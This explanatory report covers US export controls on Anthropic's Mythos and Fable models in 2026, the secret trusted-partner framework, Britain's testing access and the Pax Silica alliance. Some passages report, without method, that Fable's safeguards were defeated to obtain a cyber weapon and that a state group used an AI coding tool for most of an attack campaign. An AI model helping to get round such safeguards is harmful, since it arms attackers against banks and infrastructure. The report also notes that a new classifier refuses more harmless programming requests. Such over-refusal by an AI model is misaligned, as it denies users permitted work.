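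Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, appealed to American self-interest at a working lunch on 17 June. She told the leaders and the heads of the AI companies that Europe and the United States use each other's technology and have interconnected financial systems (The National, 2026). Her point was strongest for banks, because a successful attack on a large European bank could quickly become a problem for American ones. Cybersecurity experts expected models like Mythos to speed up attacks on banks' systems, and Reuters reported that no European bank had been able to use Mythos to look for weaknesses in its own systems.

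The G7 leaders adopted nine statements at the summit. None was devoted to AI, but the one on the economy included a paragraph about it. Some headlines made this look like a stronger result. *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), a Reuters report published by techpartner.news, was right that a joint statement pledged closer coordination on advanced AI, and dpa's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026) was right that the leaders had not agreed on a joint declaration.

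In one paragraph of their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), G7 leaders asked finance ministers and central bankers to keep discussing the opportunities and risks of frontier models. They also asked the group's cyber experts to share more information and encouraged more dialogue between cybersecurity agencies. The paragraph does not mention who may use the models, trusted partners or the American order. Elsewhere in the statement, the leaders called on all countries to "avoid arbitrary export restrictions" on energy, fertilisers and other supplies.

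Macron claimed a little more, telling reporters that the leaders had agreed to build a platform where a number of democracies would set common standards and share what they learned about security risks. Ministers were to finish the work at a meeting in September. Macron did not announce any American promise of access.

### How access came back

On 26 June, two weeks after his first letter, Lutnick sent a second. He dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for recipients on an attached list, Annex A, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. The controls on Fable stayed in place. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that the company had made "significant progress" and that he could change the list "at any time".

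Mythos, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first, probably because officials could check its few known users by name, whereas Fable was open to anyone with an account. Diplomats at Evian had used "trusted partners" for a scheme to give allies access, but the phrase now described organisations in the United States. The second letter gave no access to any allied government, bank or hospital.

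On 30 June Commerce withdrew the remaining controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported Lutnick as saying that his officials had evaluated the diversion risk the models "now presented". Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable on 1 July, at first through its own services, with the large American cloud platforms to follow. Mythos remained limited to a set of American organisations while the company and the government discussed wider access, including for partners abroad.

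The officials who had expected a worldwide rollback were right. The allies regained access to Fable because Commerce lifted the control for everyone, and nothing suggests that Britain or France regained it sooner by asking.

Access returned on conditions that Anthropic accepted and foreign governments had no part in setting. The company agreed to look for and deal with security risks, according to DW. It also agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. A user in Denmark could therefore lose Fable again if Anthropic broke its commitments to the US government.

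Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but the classifier also refuses more harmless requests in ordinary programming work, which affects users everywhere. Anthropic also promised to give US government evaluators early access to models that push the frontier in areas that matter to national security, along with staff and computing power for their tests.

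### A control on a running service

Commerce had often used is-informed letters to stop chip shipments to particular customers in China. Officials could name the item and the buyer, and customs officers could stop the goods at the border. No goods are shipped when someone in Madrid uses Fable, so Commerce applied the restriction to the user. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before treated a model itself as the controlled item.

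The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Inspectors can count chips by serial number and visit the building that holds them. An online service has no such chokepoint. Its operator can shut it down or try to determine each user's nationality, which takes longer than ninety minutes.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act that lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The second ground is a poor fit for the order. The risk that Chinese intelligence might obtain a model is a reason to keep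 it from China and from anyone likely to pass it on, but Lutnick applied it to all foreigners without explaining why. According to Gizmodo, he also did not mention cybersecurity in the letter, although that was the reason officials gave reporters.

Lawyers at Mayer Brown concede that public information about the models' offensive abilities gave some factual support to a finding of risk, but they found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on such grounds.

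Whether Commerce had this power depends largely on the word "release". Earlier advisory opinions on cloud software are one obstacle for the department, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds others. A deemed export requires a release, and BIS explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology, not just give someone potential access to it. The regulations also exclude object code, the machine-readable form in which people run most programs, from the rule on deemed exports. Someone who uses Fable sees even less of its workings than someone who has a copy of a compiled program.

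Commerce's best reply would probably be that access lets foreigners acquire the technology gradually through distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The essay counters that engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code, with effort, and BIS has never treated that possibility as a release. The comparison is good but not decisive. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek extracted its models' abilities through distillation, so Commerce could argue that this route is proven, while reverse engineering is laborious. Even so, that argument would justify limits on bulk use more easily than a ban on every foreign user.

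The essay mentions another possible defence, an exception in the regulations for software already in wide circulation. Fable was on general sale when the letter arrived.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court to cancel the order. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which left little for a court to undo. Lutnick conceded nothing about his powers and claimed a right to reimpose the requirement. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026).

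Mayer Brown points to a more conventional method, in which BIS could publish a control in its temporary category for newly sensitive items once officials knew which technical features worried them. Every developer and foreign customer could then see what was restricted.

### The case for acting

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the fullest defence of the bans. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said a credible partner of both the administration and Anthropic had shown that someone could defeat Fable's safeguards and obtain what amounted to a working cyber weapon. In Sacks's account, the administration asked Anthropic to repair the fault or withdraw the model, the company refused, and officials reluctantly imposed export controls. The White House called the bans "a last resort", according to CEPA, a Washington think tank on transatlantic affairs.

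Evidence supported the fear of AI-assisted attacks. Woodward and Rogoyski recount how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding tool against about thirty organisations in 2025, with the tool doing an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The group got into only a few of them and relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems, but it was using an older model than Fable.

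Defenders of the action can also say that officials had no better tool. Trump's executive order on frontier models was ten days old, and agencies had until August to set up a formal process for assessing what a model could do in a cyberattack. Just Security's analysts, who criticised the action's secrecy and breadth, accepted that Commerce might have only one-off private directives to use unless the government adopted broader safety rules. Fable was already on sale, so each day of delay would have given attackers more time to find the same technique.

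Anthropic disputed the danger. It tested other models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same flaws that Fable had identified in Amazon's report. A control achieves little if attackers can get the same ability elsewhere. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders, from firms including Nvidia and Adobe, made a similar argument in an open letter and called Anthropic's models an incremental advance over their rivals. They added that the ban hindered the people who repair software. Tech Policy Press describes the opposing view that a dangerous ability is a reason for control regardless of what else is on the market.

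Later evidence indicates that officials had a good reason to worry about who could use Mythos, which Anthropic was already giving only to selected organisations, but a much weaker one for withdrawing Fable. In July British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model at the time, on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code in web browsers. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it achieved the most serious kind of break-in on none of them, while the most capable closed models averaged twenty. The evaluators had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the result shows that a model like Mythos has abilities that attackers could not get from a free download. It does not show what attackers could get from Fable with its safeguards on, whereas Anthropic's tests concern what Amazon's technique actually got out of it.

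### The case against

Critics objected most to the lack of published criteria. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, and Amodei had argued for such a power in an essay days before the letter arrived. But the company wanted a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Rozenshtein, writing in *Lawfare*, called the order "standardless" and argued that Congress would have to set the terms if Washington meant to switch frontier models on and off. Without published criteria, a ministry in an importing country such as the Netherlands cannot prepare to meet the standard or tell whether the next model it buys will fall short of it.

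The circumstances also raised doubts about the government's motive. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, after a dispute over military uses of its models, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly welcomed the June order. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to control other companies' models with comparable cyber abilities. This does not prove that officials meant to punish the company, but allied users may have lost access partly because of a domestic dispute that their own governments could do nothing about.

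RUSI's analysts, Woodward and Rogoyski, and several allied politicians focused on how allies were treated. Britain's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, called AI capability the central question for the country's defence, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis. Carney's comparison describes the risk of such shutdowns better than it describes this one, since a bank or power company can survive nineteen days without a model that had been out for only three. But the critics are right that being an ally made no difference. Britain had helped test the model and still could not get an exemption.

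Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026) that the cutoff showed the thinking behind the American AI Exports Program no longer mattered to decision makers. The governments that the program courts learned in June how suddenly Washington could withdraw part of a package. RUSI's analysts see an opening for Chinese companies and their open models, though this is a forecast. They note that Singapore's national program builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and that Huawei markets DeepSeek's models in Africa and Latin America.

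Those customers were already turning to Chinese models, so the examples do not show that the June order drove anyone away. The test of Kimi K3 also indicates that foreign buyers have few alternatives for the strongest capabilities. The order is more likely to affect the next round of contracts, in which buyers who once chose only an American model may insist on an open one as a backup.

Graylin and Rosenwasser, also in *Lawfare*, go further, arguing that the United States cannot stop the spread of frontier AI through export controls at all and should regulate AI better at home. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises both the ban and its reversal, arguing that such volatility undercuts efforts to govern AI internationally. Commerce corrected its mistake over Fable within three weeks, which is quick for a government. But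 it imposed and lifted the controls by letter, leaving foreign users with no rule that would stop it from imposing them again.

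## Who decides now which foreign users get the most capable models?

American developers choose who may use their strongest models, but since June 2026 they have done so together with US officials, who can ask them to hold a model back. The officials have not published which partners they accept or why. Most foreign customers can still buy any model on general sale, such as Fable. The arrangement matters most for testers who want to examine a model before its release, and for models like Mythos, which developers keep off general sale because these models are good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

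### An order and an unpublished framework

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Most of it concerns the defence of American computer systems, but one section gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and to design a voluntary framework with developers.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers that take part may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". They also work with officials to choose those partners, which get the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

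Suppose a developer has a covered model ready on 1 March. Officials could have exclusive access for the rest of the month, the chosen partners would get the model in April, and ordinary customers would get it some time after that. A foreign testing agency that used to receive models in the first week would have to wait until April, and would get this one then only if it was a chosen partner.

On paper, participation is voluntary. Trump specified that the section does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for releasing a model. He did not mention foreign partners, either to exclude them or to promise them access.

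The US government was already testing models before their release. In May it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had updated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The order added the classified threshold and gave officials a role in choosing who gets access next.

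Officials began approving partners before the framework existed. In late June, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI announced the restriction on 26 June, according to an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast, *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026).

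Officials went through the finished framework with companies on 4 August. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms attended, according to Fortune (2026). Three people familiar with the discussions said the White House did not plan to publish the framework and would give the details only to companies in the process (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). It was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment on this, and the British government did not reply.

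The review covers only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). A developer that publishes a model's weights makes it available to every foreign government without official approval. This gap matters less while open models trail closed ones on the hardest cyber tasks, as Kimi K3 did in the July tests.

By September, a place on the list was possibly one of the most sought-after things in corporate America, but outsiders knew little about the programme, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*. If large American firms could not find out how to qualify, a bank in Vienna had little chance. Even governments on good terms with Washington wanted more say. In July, Omran Sharaf, the United Arab Emirates' assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, argued that trusted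 partners should help shape the controls instead of having them imposed, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*.

### Glasswing, Daybreak and the EU

Anthropic and OpenAI kept their own lists of approved users before the government had one. Anthropic introduced Mythos in April to a handful of partners through Project Glasswing. The programme has mostly admitted financial institutions, large technology companies and cloud providers such as Amazon, according to Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*, a rewrite of an Australian newspaper report. OpenAI has a similar group, Daybreak, for its cybersecurity model.

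The number of foreign organisations in Glasswing is uncertain. Reuters reported in June that organisations in more than 15 countries already had Mythos, whereas Axios reported that Anthropic had promised to add 150 organisations across more than 15 countries. Anthropic may have admitted only some of the 150 before the June shutdown. When it announced Mythos 5.1 in September, it offered that version only to American organisations. It is unclear whether any foreign member had regained access to the older version by December.

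Lifting an export control may not be enough to restore an ally's access, as the European Union's experience shows. According to Chatham House, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it days later. Chatham House's analysts presumed that the EU would regain access once Commerce lifted the controls, but that did not happen straight away. On 1 July a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the EU was looking forward to "intensifying" its discussions with Anthropic about joining Glasswing. Commerce had removed the legal obstacle, but the EU still needed Anthropic to admit it, and Anthropic was still discussing foreign partners with the US government.

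Regnier added that the EU had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's cybersecurity model, in the meantime. So an ally that one American developer has not admitted may already be working with another, at least as long as officials do not intervene with the second developer. A week earlier, officials had asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6.

### Requests and approvals

In July, CNBC and the White House gave conflicting accounts of who chose the partners. CNBC reported on 17 July that the administration had started dictating which companies could use the latest frontier models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had made until then. Its article, reposted by ChinaTechNews.com as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cited two unnamed people. According to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic's Most Powerful*, the administration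 could use Gold Eagle, a newly launched cybersecurity programme, to decide who got early access, and future releases might need explicit approval for the partners taking part. A White House official denied giving approvals and said that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

The order supports the official on the legal point. Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse, apparently Gold Eagle, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The order does not give it the task of deciding who may use a model. However, the companies' behavior has been closer to what CNBC's sources described. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 when officials asked, and Anthropic wrote in September that it was coordinating with the government to give Mythos 5.1 to more partners at home and abroad.

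The June letter probably explains much of this compliance, since developers know that refusing a White House request could lead to a similar order. The administration can therefore get most of the effect of a formal approval system without creating one.

Developers decide whether to submit a model for review, what safeguards to put on the version they sell, which countries to sell it in and which organisations to propose for early access. The NSA director decides whether a model is covered. The Office of the National Cyber Director can ask for delays and limits, and Commerce can turn a request into a licence requirement. Companies and officials choose the trusted partners together, so a foreign applicant that hears nothing cannot tell which of them turned it down.

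### Britain's early look

Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023, has had better access to unreleased American models than almost any other foreign body. It measures what the most advanced models can do and how people might misuse them. Bloomberg describes it as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, but it cannot require developers to submit models and relies on them to do so voluntarily. By April 2026 it had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others.

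Early testing gives British ministers evidence about a model from outside the company that built it, while there is still time to warn hospitals and power companies. It also helps developers, because faults are easier to fix before millions of people are using the model. RUSI's analysts argue that outside evaluators will need more access as models improve, because ways around the safeguards become harder to find.

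Other importing countries also benefit from the institute's early access. In April the institute tested Mythos and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses. Liz Kendall, the minister responsible for the institute at the time, said many countries then wanted to learn from its work (ARY News, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*). Britain's technology department, DSIT (2026), says the institute shares its methods with research bodies in the major economies through an international network and direct partnerships. If British testers lose early access, Australian and Japanese officials learn less too.

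In September the institute lost part of that access. Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1 and did not explain why, according to Bloomberg's report in Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He also said the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, reports that Anthropic twice declined to submit a model within a month.

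A likely reason, which Politico reported on 24 September, is that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a senior American official told Politico that Washington wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received a model. The official said the request was justified "because they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model.

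The executive order provides for a first look by the US government, so Britain could expect some delay. But OpenAI had let the institute test Astra before its release that same month. Either American officials had finished looking at Astra in time, or they had not applied the policy as consistently as the official claimed.

The security argument has some force. Each additional organisation with access to a dangerous model is another place where someone could steal or misuse that access, and the United States has many systems to repair. The argument is weaker for this institute, which had already tested Mythos and Fable for the companies concerned. Delay also means that a fault British testers would have found in the first week may still be there at launch.

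The report also embarrassed the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had met Trump in New York two days earlier and had spent the week proposing a leading role for the institute in AI safety. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme". British officials played down the request and said the two governments were working closely together.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed the decision. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that Britain would keep access to the most powerful models before release. He had lobbied for the change, according to the Telegraph, and he gave credit to a recent summit with King Charles III that had brought together ministers and technology executives. In June the White House had refused to exempt Britain from the Anthropic ban, but this time the British government got what it asked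 for within three weeks.

It is less clear how much Washington conceded. Britain made the announcement, and representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The order still offers the US government up to 30 days with a new model first, so the institute may have regained only access before public release. Narayan said he was very confident that the institute would be able to test the latest generation of models. Pressed on how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to Bloomberg's report in NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

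### What the Five Eyes ministers agreed

A month before Politico's report, an American minister had joined four close allies in making a contrary promise. The Five Eyes intelligence-sharing countries are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Their home affairs, interior and security ministers met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August and issued a communiqué, which Australia's Department of Home Affairs published as *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026).

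The ministers committed to work more closely with industry, "including enabling timely access to frontier models". They did not say whether police forces, security agencies or companies would get this access, or how soon would count as timely. Its stated purpose, supporting secure innovation and strengthening cyber security, is almost word for word the purpose of the trusted partners in Trump's order. American officials may have supplied the wording. If so, the commitment may amount to little more than an acceptance that allies can be among the trusted partners, which was still unclear at the start of August.

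The ministers promised less on scrutiny. They discussed which characteristics of a model might require more attention from governments and shared lessons from national AI emergency exercises. The communiqué contains no agreed list of these characteristics and no plan for joint testing. Interior ministers also do not control the NSA or the Office of the National Cyber Director, which may explain why the promise gave Britain's testers no visible protection in September.

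Some American politicians want a firmer commitment. In November Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, told an Australian newspaper that Australia should have priority access to the most capable American AI tools. She also called for closer collaboration with the Five Eyes, particularly Australia and Britain, and said the administration had been wrong to withhold Mythos from them. Trahan sits on the House Energy and Commerce Committee and is working on AI legislation with a Republican, Jay Obernolte. Her remarks carried more weight than they would have in the summer, because the Democrats had just won a majority in Congress.

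She made those remarks in an interview, though, and nobody has turned them into a rule. David Wroe, who works on AI security at the Australian organisation Good Ancestors, welcomed her position but said he understood why American companies and officials were careful about such powerful tools. Giving Australia priority would also leave open the larger question of which foreign users get access, since German and Japanese banks face the same attackers and are outside the Five Eyes.

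### The position in December 2026

The administration has since paid more attention to how models behave than to who abroad may use them. On 29 September it signed a voluntary accord with large technology companies on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Its AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

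Members of the task force met the accord's signatories again on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The milestones do not cover foreign partners. A clean audit might help a developer persuade Commerce that a model is safe to sell abroad, but the government has not promised to take audits into account.

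The table gives the position in early December by type of user. "General sale" means the versions that developers offer to the public.

| User | What it can get | Who decides | Are the criteria public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied government agency | Models on general sale, and sometimes restricted ones: the EU had GPT-5.5-Cyber in July. Britain's AI Security Institute also has a promise of tests before release. | The developer, subject to requests from the White House and orders from Commerce | No |
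| Allied bank | Models on general sale. Mythos only through Project Glasswing, whose newest version went only to American organisations in September. | The developer and US officials together | No |
| Ordinary foreign firm | Models on general sale, and any open-weight model | The developer, unless Commerce imposes a licence requirement | Partly. Developers publish their terms of use, but Commerce has not said what would make it act. |
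| Non-allied government, such as China's or Russia's | Open-weight models, but no known place in the American programmes | Whoever publishes the weights. For closed American models, the developer and Commerce. | Partly. US regulations name the countries under embargo, but the rules for choosing trusted partners are secret. |

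## What does a country get by joining Pax Silica?

Pax Silica is a US-led group of governments that cooperate on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, launched it in December 2025, and by August 2026 it had 25 signatories. Its three short texts are legally non-binding statements of intent. A country that joins gets a seat at meetings, a chance to take part in joint projects and some help buying American AI products. None of the texts gives the country a chip licence or the right to use a model.

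### The declaration of December 2025

NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reprints the founding declaration, which is little more than a page long. In it, the signatories encourage partnerships on technologies that include frontier models, computing power and semiconductors. They intend to work together on investment security and to respond to other countries' unfair trade practices. They also want data centres and networks free from the control of "countries or entities of concern".

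The signatories offer something like access in one sentence, which commits them to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full stack of technologies shaping the AI economy. "Full stack" usually means every layer from chips to applications, so on a generous reading the sentence covers both Nvidia's chips and Anthropic's models. But the signatories commit only to trying. The text also does not define a trusted partner, set a date or name an office to which a partner could apply. It does not equate trusted partners with signatories.

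The wording has since become milder. In September 2026 the Lithuanian government's website carried a *Pax Silica Declaration* that no longer mentions President Trump or countries of concern. It calls for reducing "excessive" rather than "coercive" dependencies, and criticises overcapacity in general rather than "state-backed" overcapacity. This version was probably the standard one by November, because the San Francisco Declaration cites the founding text in the newer wording. The changes would make signing easier for governments that trade heavily with China or did not want to endorse an appeal by Trump. The sentence about access is the same in both versions.

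### The AI statement of June 2026

At a second summit in Washington on 25 June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. The signatories support regulation that encourages innovation and investment. According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), they are committing to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. They also plan joint research on energy, minerals and semiconductors, and will look for ways to export their AI technology together.

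The signatories intend to work together to "expand access to AI compute" and to advance "trusted AI models", both open and closed. They do not say who will supply the computing power or who will receive it.

Countries can sign this statement without joining Pax Silica. Lithuania signed it in June (Kauno diena, *Lietuva prisijungė prie JAV iniciatyvos stiprinti bendradarbiavimą dirbtinio intelekto srityje*), but in September it was still only planning to sign Pax Silica's founding declaration (Daily Baltic, *Budrys*, 2026). The statement favours light regulation, but Lithuania, as an EU member, must still apply the AI Act.

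Helberg told the summit that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. At the time, the Commerce Department's 12 June order was still keeping Fable and Mythos switched off.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 the United States signed a third text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) includes the full text and the State Department's commentary.

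The declaration mainly defines two terms. Sensitive technologies are the goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains whose theft or transfer to "hostile actors" would bring a real military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, transport and communications networks, energy systems and the digital platforms that coordinate them. The definitions are broad enough to cover both a frontier model's weights and a container terminal in Busan. The signatories affirm that protecting both is a shared endeavour, but they have no common list of items to control and no duty to restrict any particular export.

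The signatories also resolved to set up working groups. The State Department proposed five, covering pro-innovation policies, the use of AI in important industries, supply chain cooperation, safe harbours and security hubs for supply chains, and AI security. In the preamble, the signatories recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but the rest of the text does not build on this. Key4biz's Italian analysis, *Prende vita la “dichiarazione di San Francisco” sulla corsa all’AI*, points out that the text assigns no funds, starts no new plants and divides no production capacity among the signatories.

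The text uses "super intelligence" where most governments write "artificial intelligence", because Trump renamed the technology by executive order in September. A footnote explains that some participants take the term to mean AI.

On the same day, BIS released a rule to stop companies based in China and other countries of concern from reaching advanced American chips through data centres in third countries (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). The State Department's declaration describes what partners would like to protect, whereas the Commerce Department can fine people who break the rule. A data-centre operator in Singapore would therefore need to study the rule but not the declaration.

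### Who has signed, and when

Accounts differ on who signed at the first ceremony. BowerGroupAsia's *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies* lists five countries as signing alongside the United States, with Israel only attending, while NE Global also counts the Netherlands and the UAE as signatories. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF, lists seven signatories, including the United States and Israel. ITIF's count best fits the State Department's list a month later. When Qatar joined on 12 January, the department called it the eighth country and named the other seven, MeriTalk reported.

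| Date | New signatories | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | 7 |
| 12 January 2026 | Qatar | 8 |
| Later in January | United Arab Emirates | 9 |
| February | India | 10 |
| By May | Finland, Greece, Philippines, Sweden | 14 |
| May | Norway | 15 |
| Late June | Argentina, Costa Rica, European Union, Germany, Kazakhstan, Netherlands and four others | 25 |

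The total of 15 signatories is based on two reports. RTTNews' *Norway Joins US-led Pax Silica Initiative* (2026) lists Norway as the fifteenth signatory but names only 13 others. The missing country is Greece, which appears in a list dated 10 June in Lrytas' *URM siūlo viceministrui T. Valiui suteikti įgaliojimus su JAV pasirašyti susitarimą* (2026).

Counts of Pax Silica's members in June differ by one. The State Department announced ten new members that week, according to MLex, bringing the total to 25, the figure ITIF also gives for August. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported nine new parties, and The National reported a total of 24 countries. The lower figures probably leave out the EU. That would also explain why Jeffrey Bean of the think tank ORF America counts 24 countries plus the EU in *The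 Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. He also adds Taiwan, although it has not signed.

The ten countries that signed in San Francisco are the first ten in the table, so they look more like the earliest members than an inner circle that Washington picked for merit. That fits the State Department's name for the event, the "Founders Retreat". None of the ten is in the EU.

Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported three days before the ceremony that EU countries were worried about vague definitions, the term "superintelligence" and their freedom to regulate. Helberg told the *Financial Times* that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would sign the following week, according to Anews. They had apparently not signed by 25 November, when Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of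 AI Cooperation* (2026) still referred to the United States and nine participants. It is unclear whether they signed afterwards.

### What the members bring

Most members have something the AI supply chain needs. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) matches the early ones to their contributions:

- Japan and South Korea make semiconductors.
- Australia has critical minerals, and India has engineers and a growing capacity to process minerals.
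- Israel and the United Kingdom have particular strengths in chip design.
- Qatar and the UAE have energy and a great deal of state capital.
- Singapore is a hub for networks and the regional base of many American technology companies.
- Sweden makes 5G equipment.

Norway joined to help diversify the supply of critical minerals, according to RTTNews. The Netherlands, whose contribution is ASML, attended the first summit but stayed out for six months despite repeated American invitations, then signed in June.

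Minerals matter so much because China dominates their supply. According to *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, China mines 69 percent of the world's rare earths and refines almost 90 percent. In 2023 it showed that it could use such dominance as leverage by imposing export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. Elcano expects some dependence on Chinese refining to last at least a decade, whatever the members build.

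Bean lists the absence of Canada and Mexico among the common criticisms of Pax Silica. Canada has large mineral reserves and attended the first summit as a guest, and Mexico packages and tests chips. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced processors, was also a guest in December and is still a partner that has not signed, presumably because many governments avoid signing documents alongside Taipei. Yet Taiwan contributes more to the AI supply chain than any country except the United States, and American companies have kept buying its chips, so signing does little to determine how much a country matters to the supply chain.

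### Projects so far

The most concrete project is the Pax Pass, which Helberg presented at the June summit. It is a system for members that ship valuable AI goods through Panama. Software would verify cargo and assess risk, and shippers vetted in advance would get faster processing. A vetted chipmaker in South Korea, for example, could move goods through the canal with fewer delays.

The scheme is small and at an early stage. Bean gives its budget as $50 billion, but the US State Department's *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026) puts the total for both phases at $50 million. Only American companies, non-profit organisations and universities could apply to run it, and applications closed on 20 August 2026. The first phase covers Panama. Once that phase has succeeded, the department will choose beneficiaries of the second from signatories and countries it would like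 to recruit. Members may therefore wait years for the scheme, and some countries may get it before they join.

Bean notes that Pax Pass could also help Washington enforce export controls on AI chips, because it tracks shipments live. This may be a fair exchange for a member that follows the controls, since proof that chips arrived where they should is one thing Commerce wants before it approves sales.

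The other projects are less advanced. The United States and the Philippines have proposed a 40,000-acre (16,000-hectare) AI industrial park for work such as chip packaging and mineral refining, as part of a development corridor on the island of Luzon. According to Bean, the partnerships with companies were not yet final. A Foundry School Initiative with Stanford University is meant to develop courses to train AI workers. An investor consortium, announced in March, is meant to pool money from Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and the UAE's Mubadala, but Bean was still waiting for its first successes.

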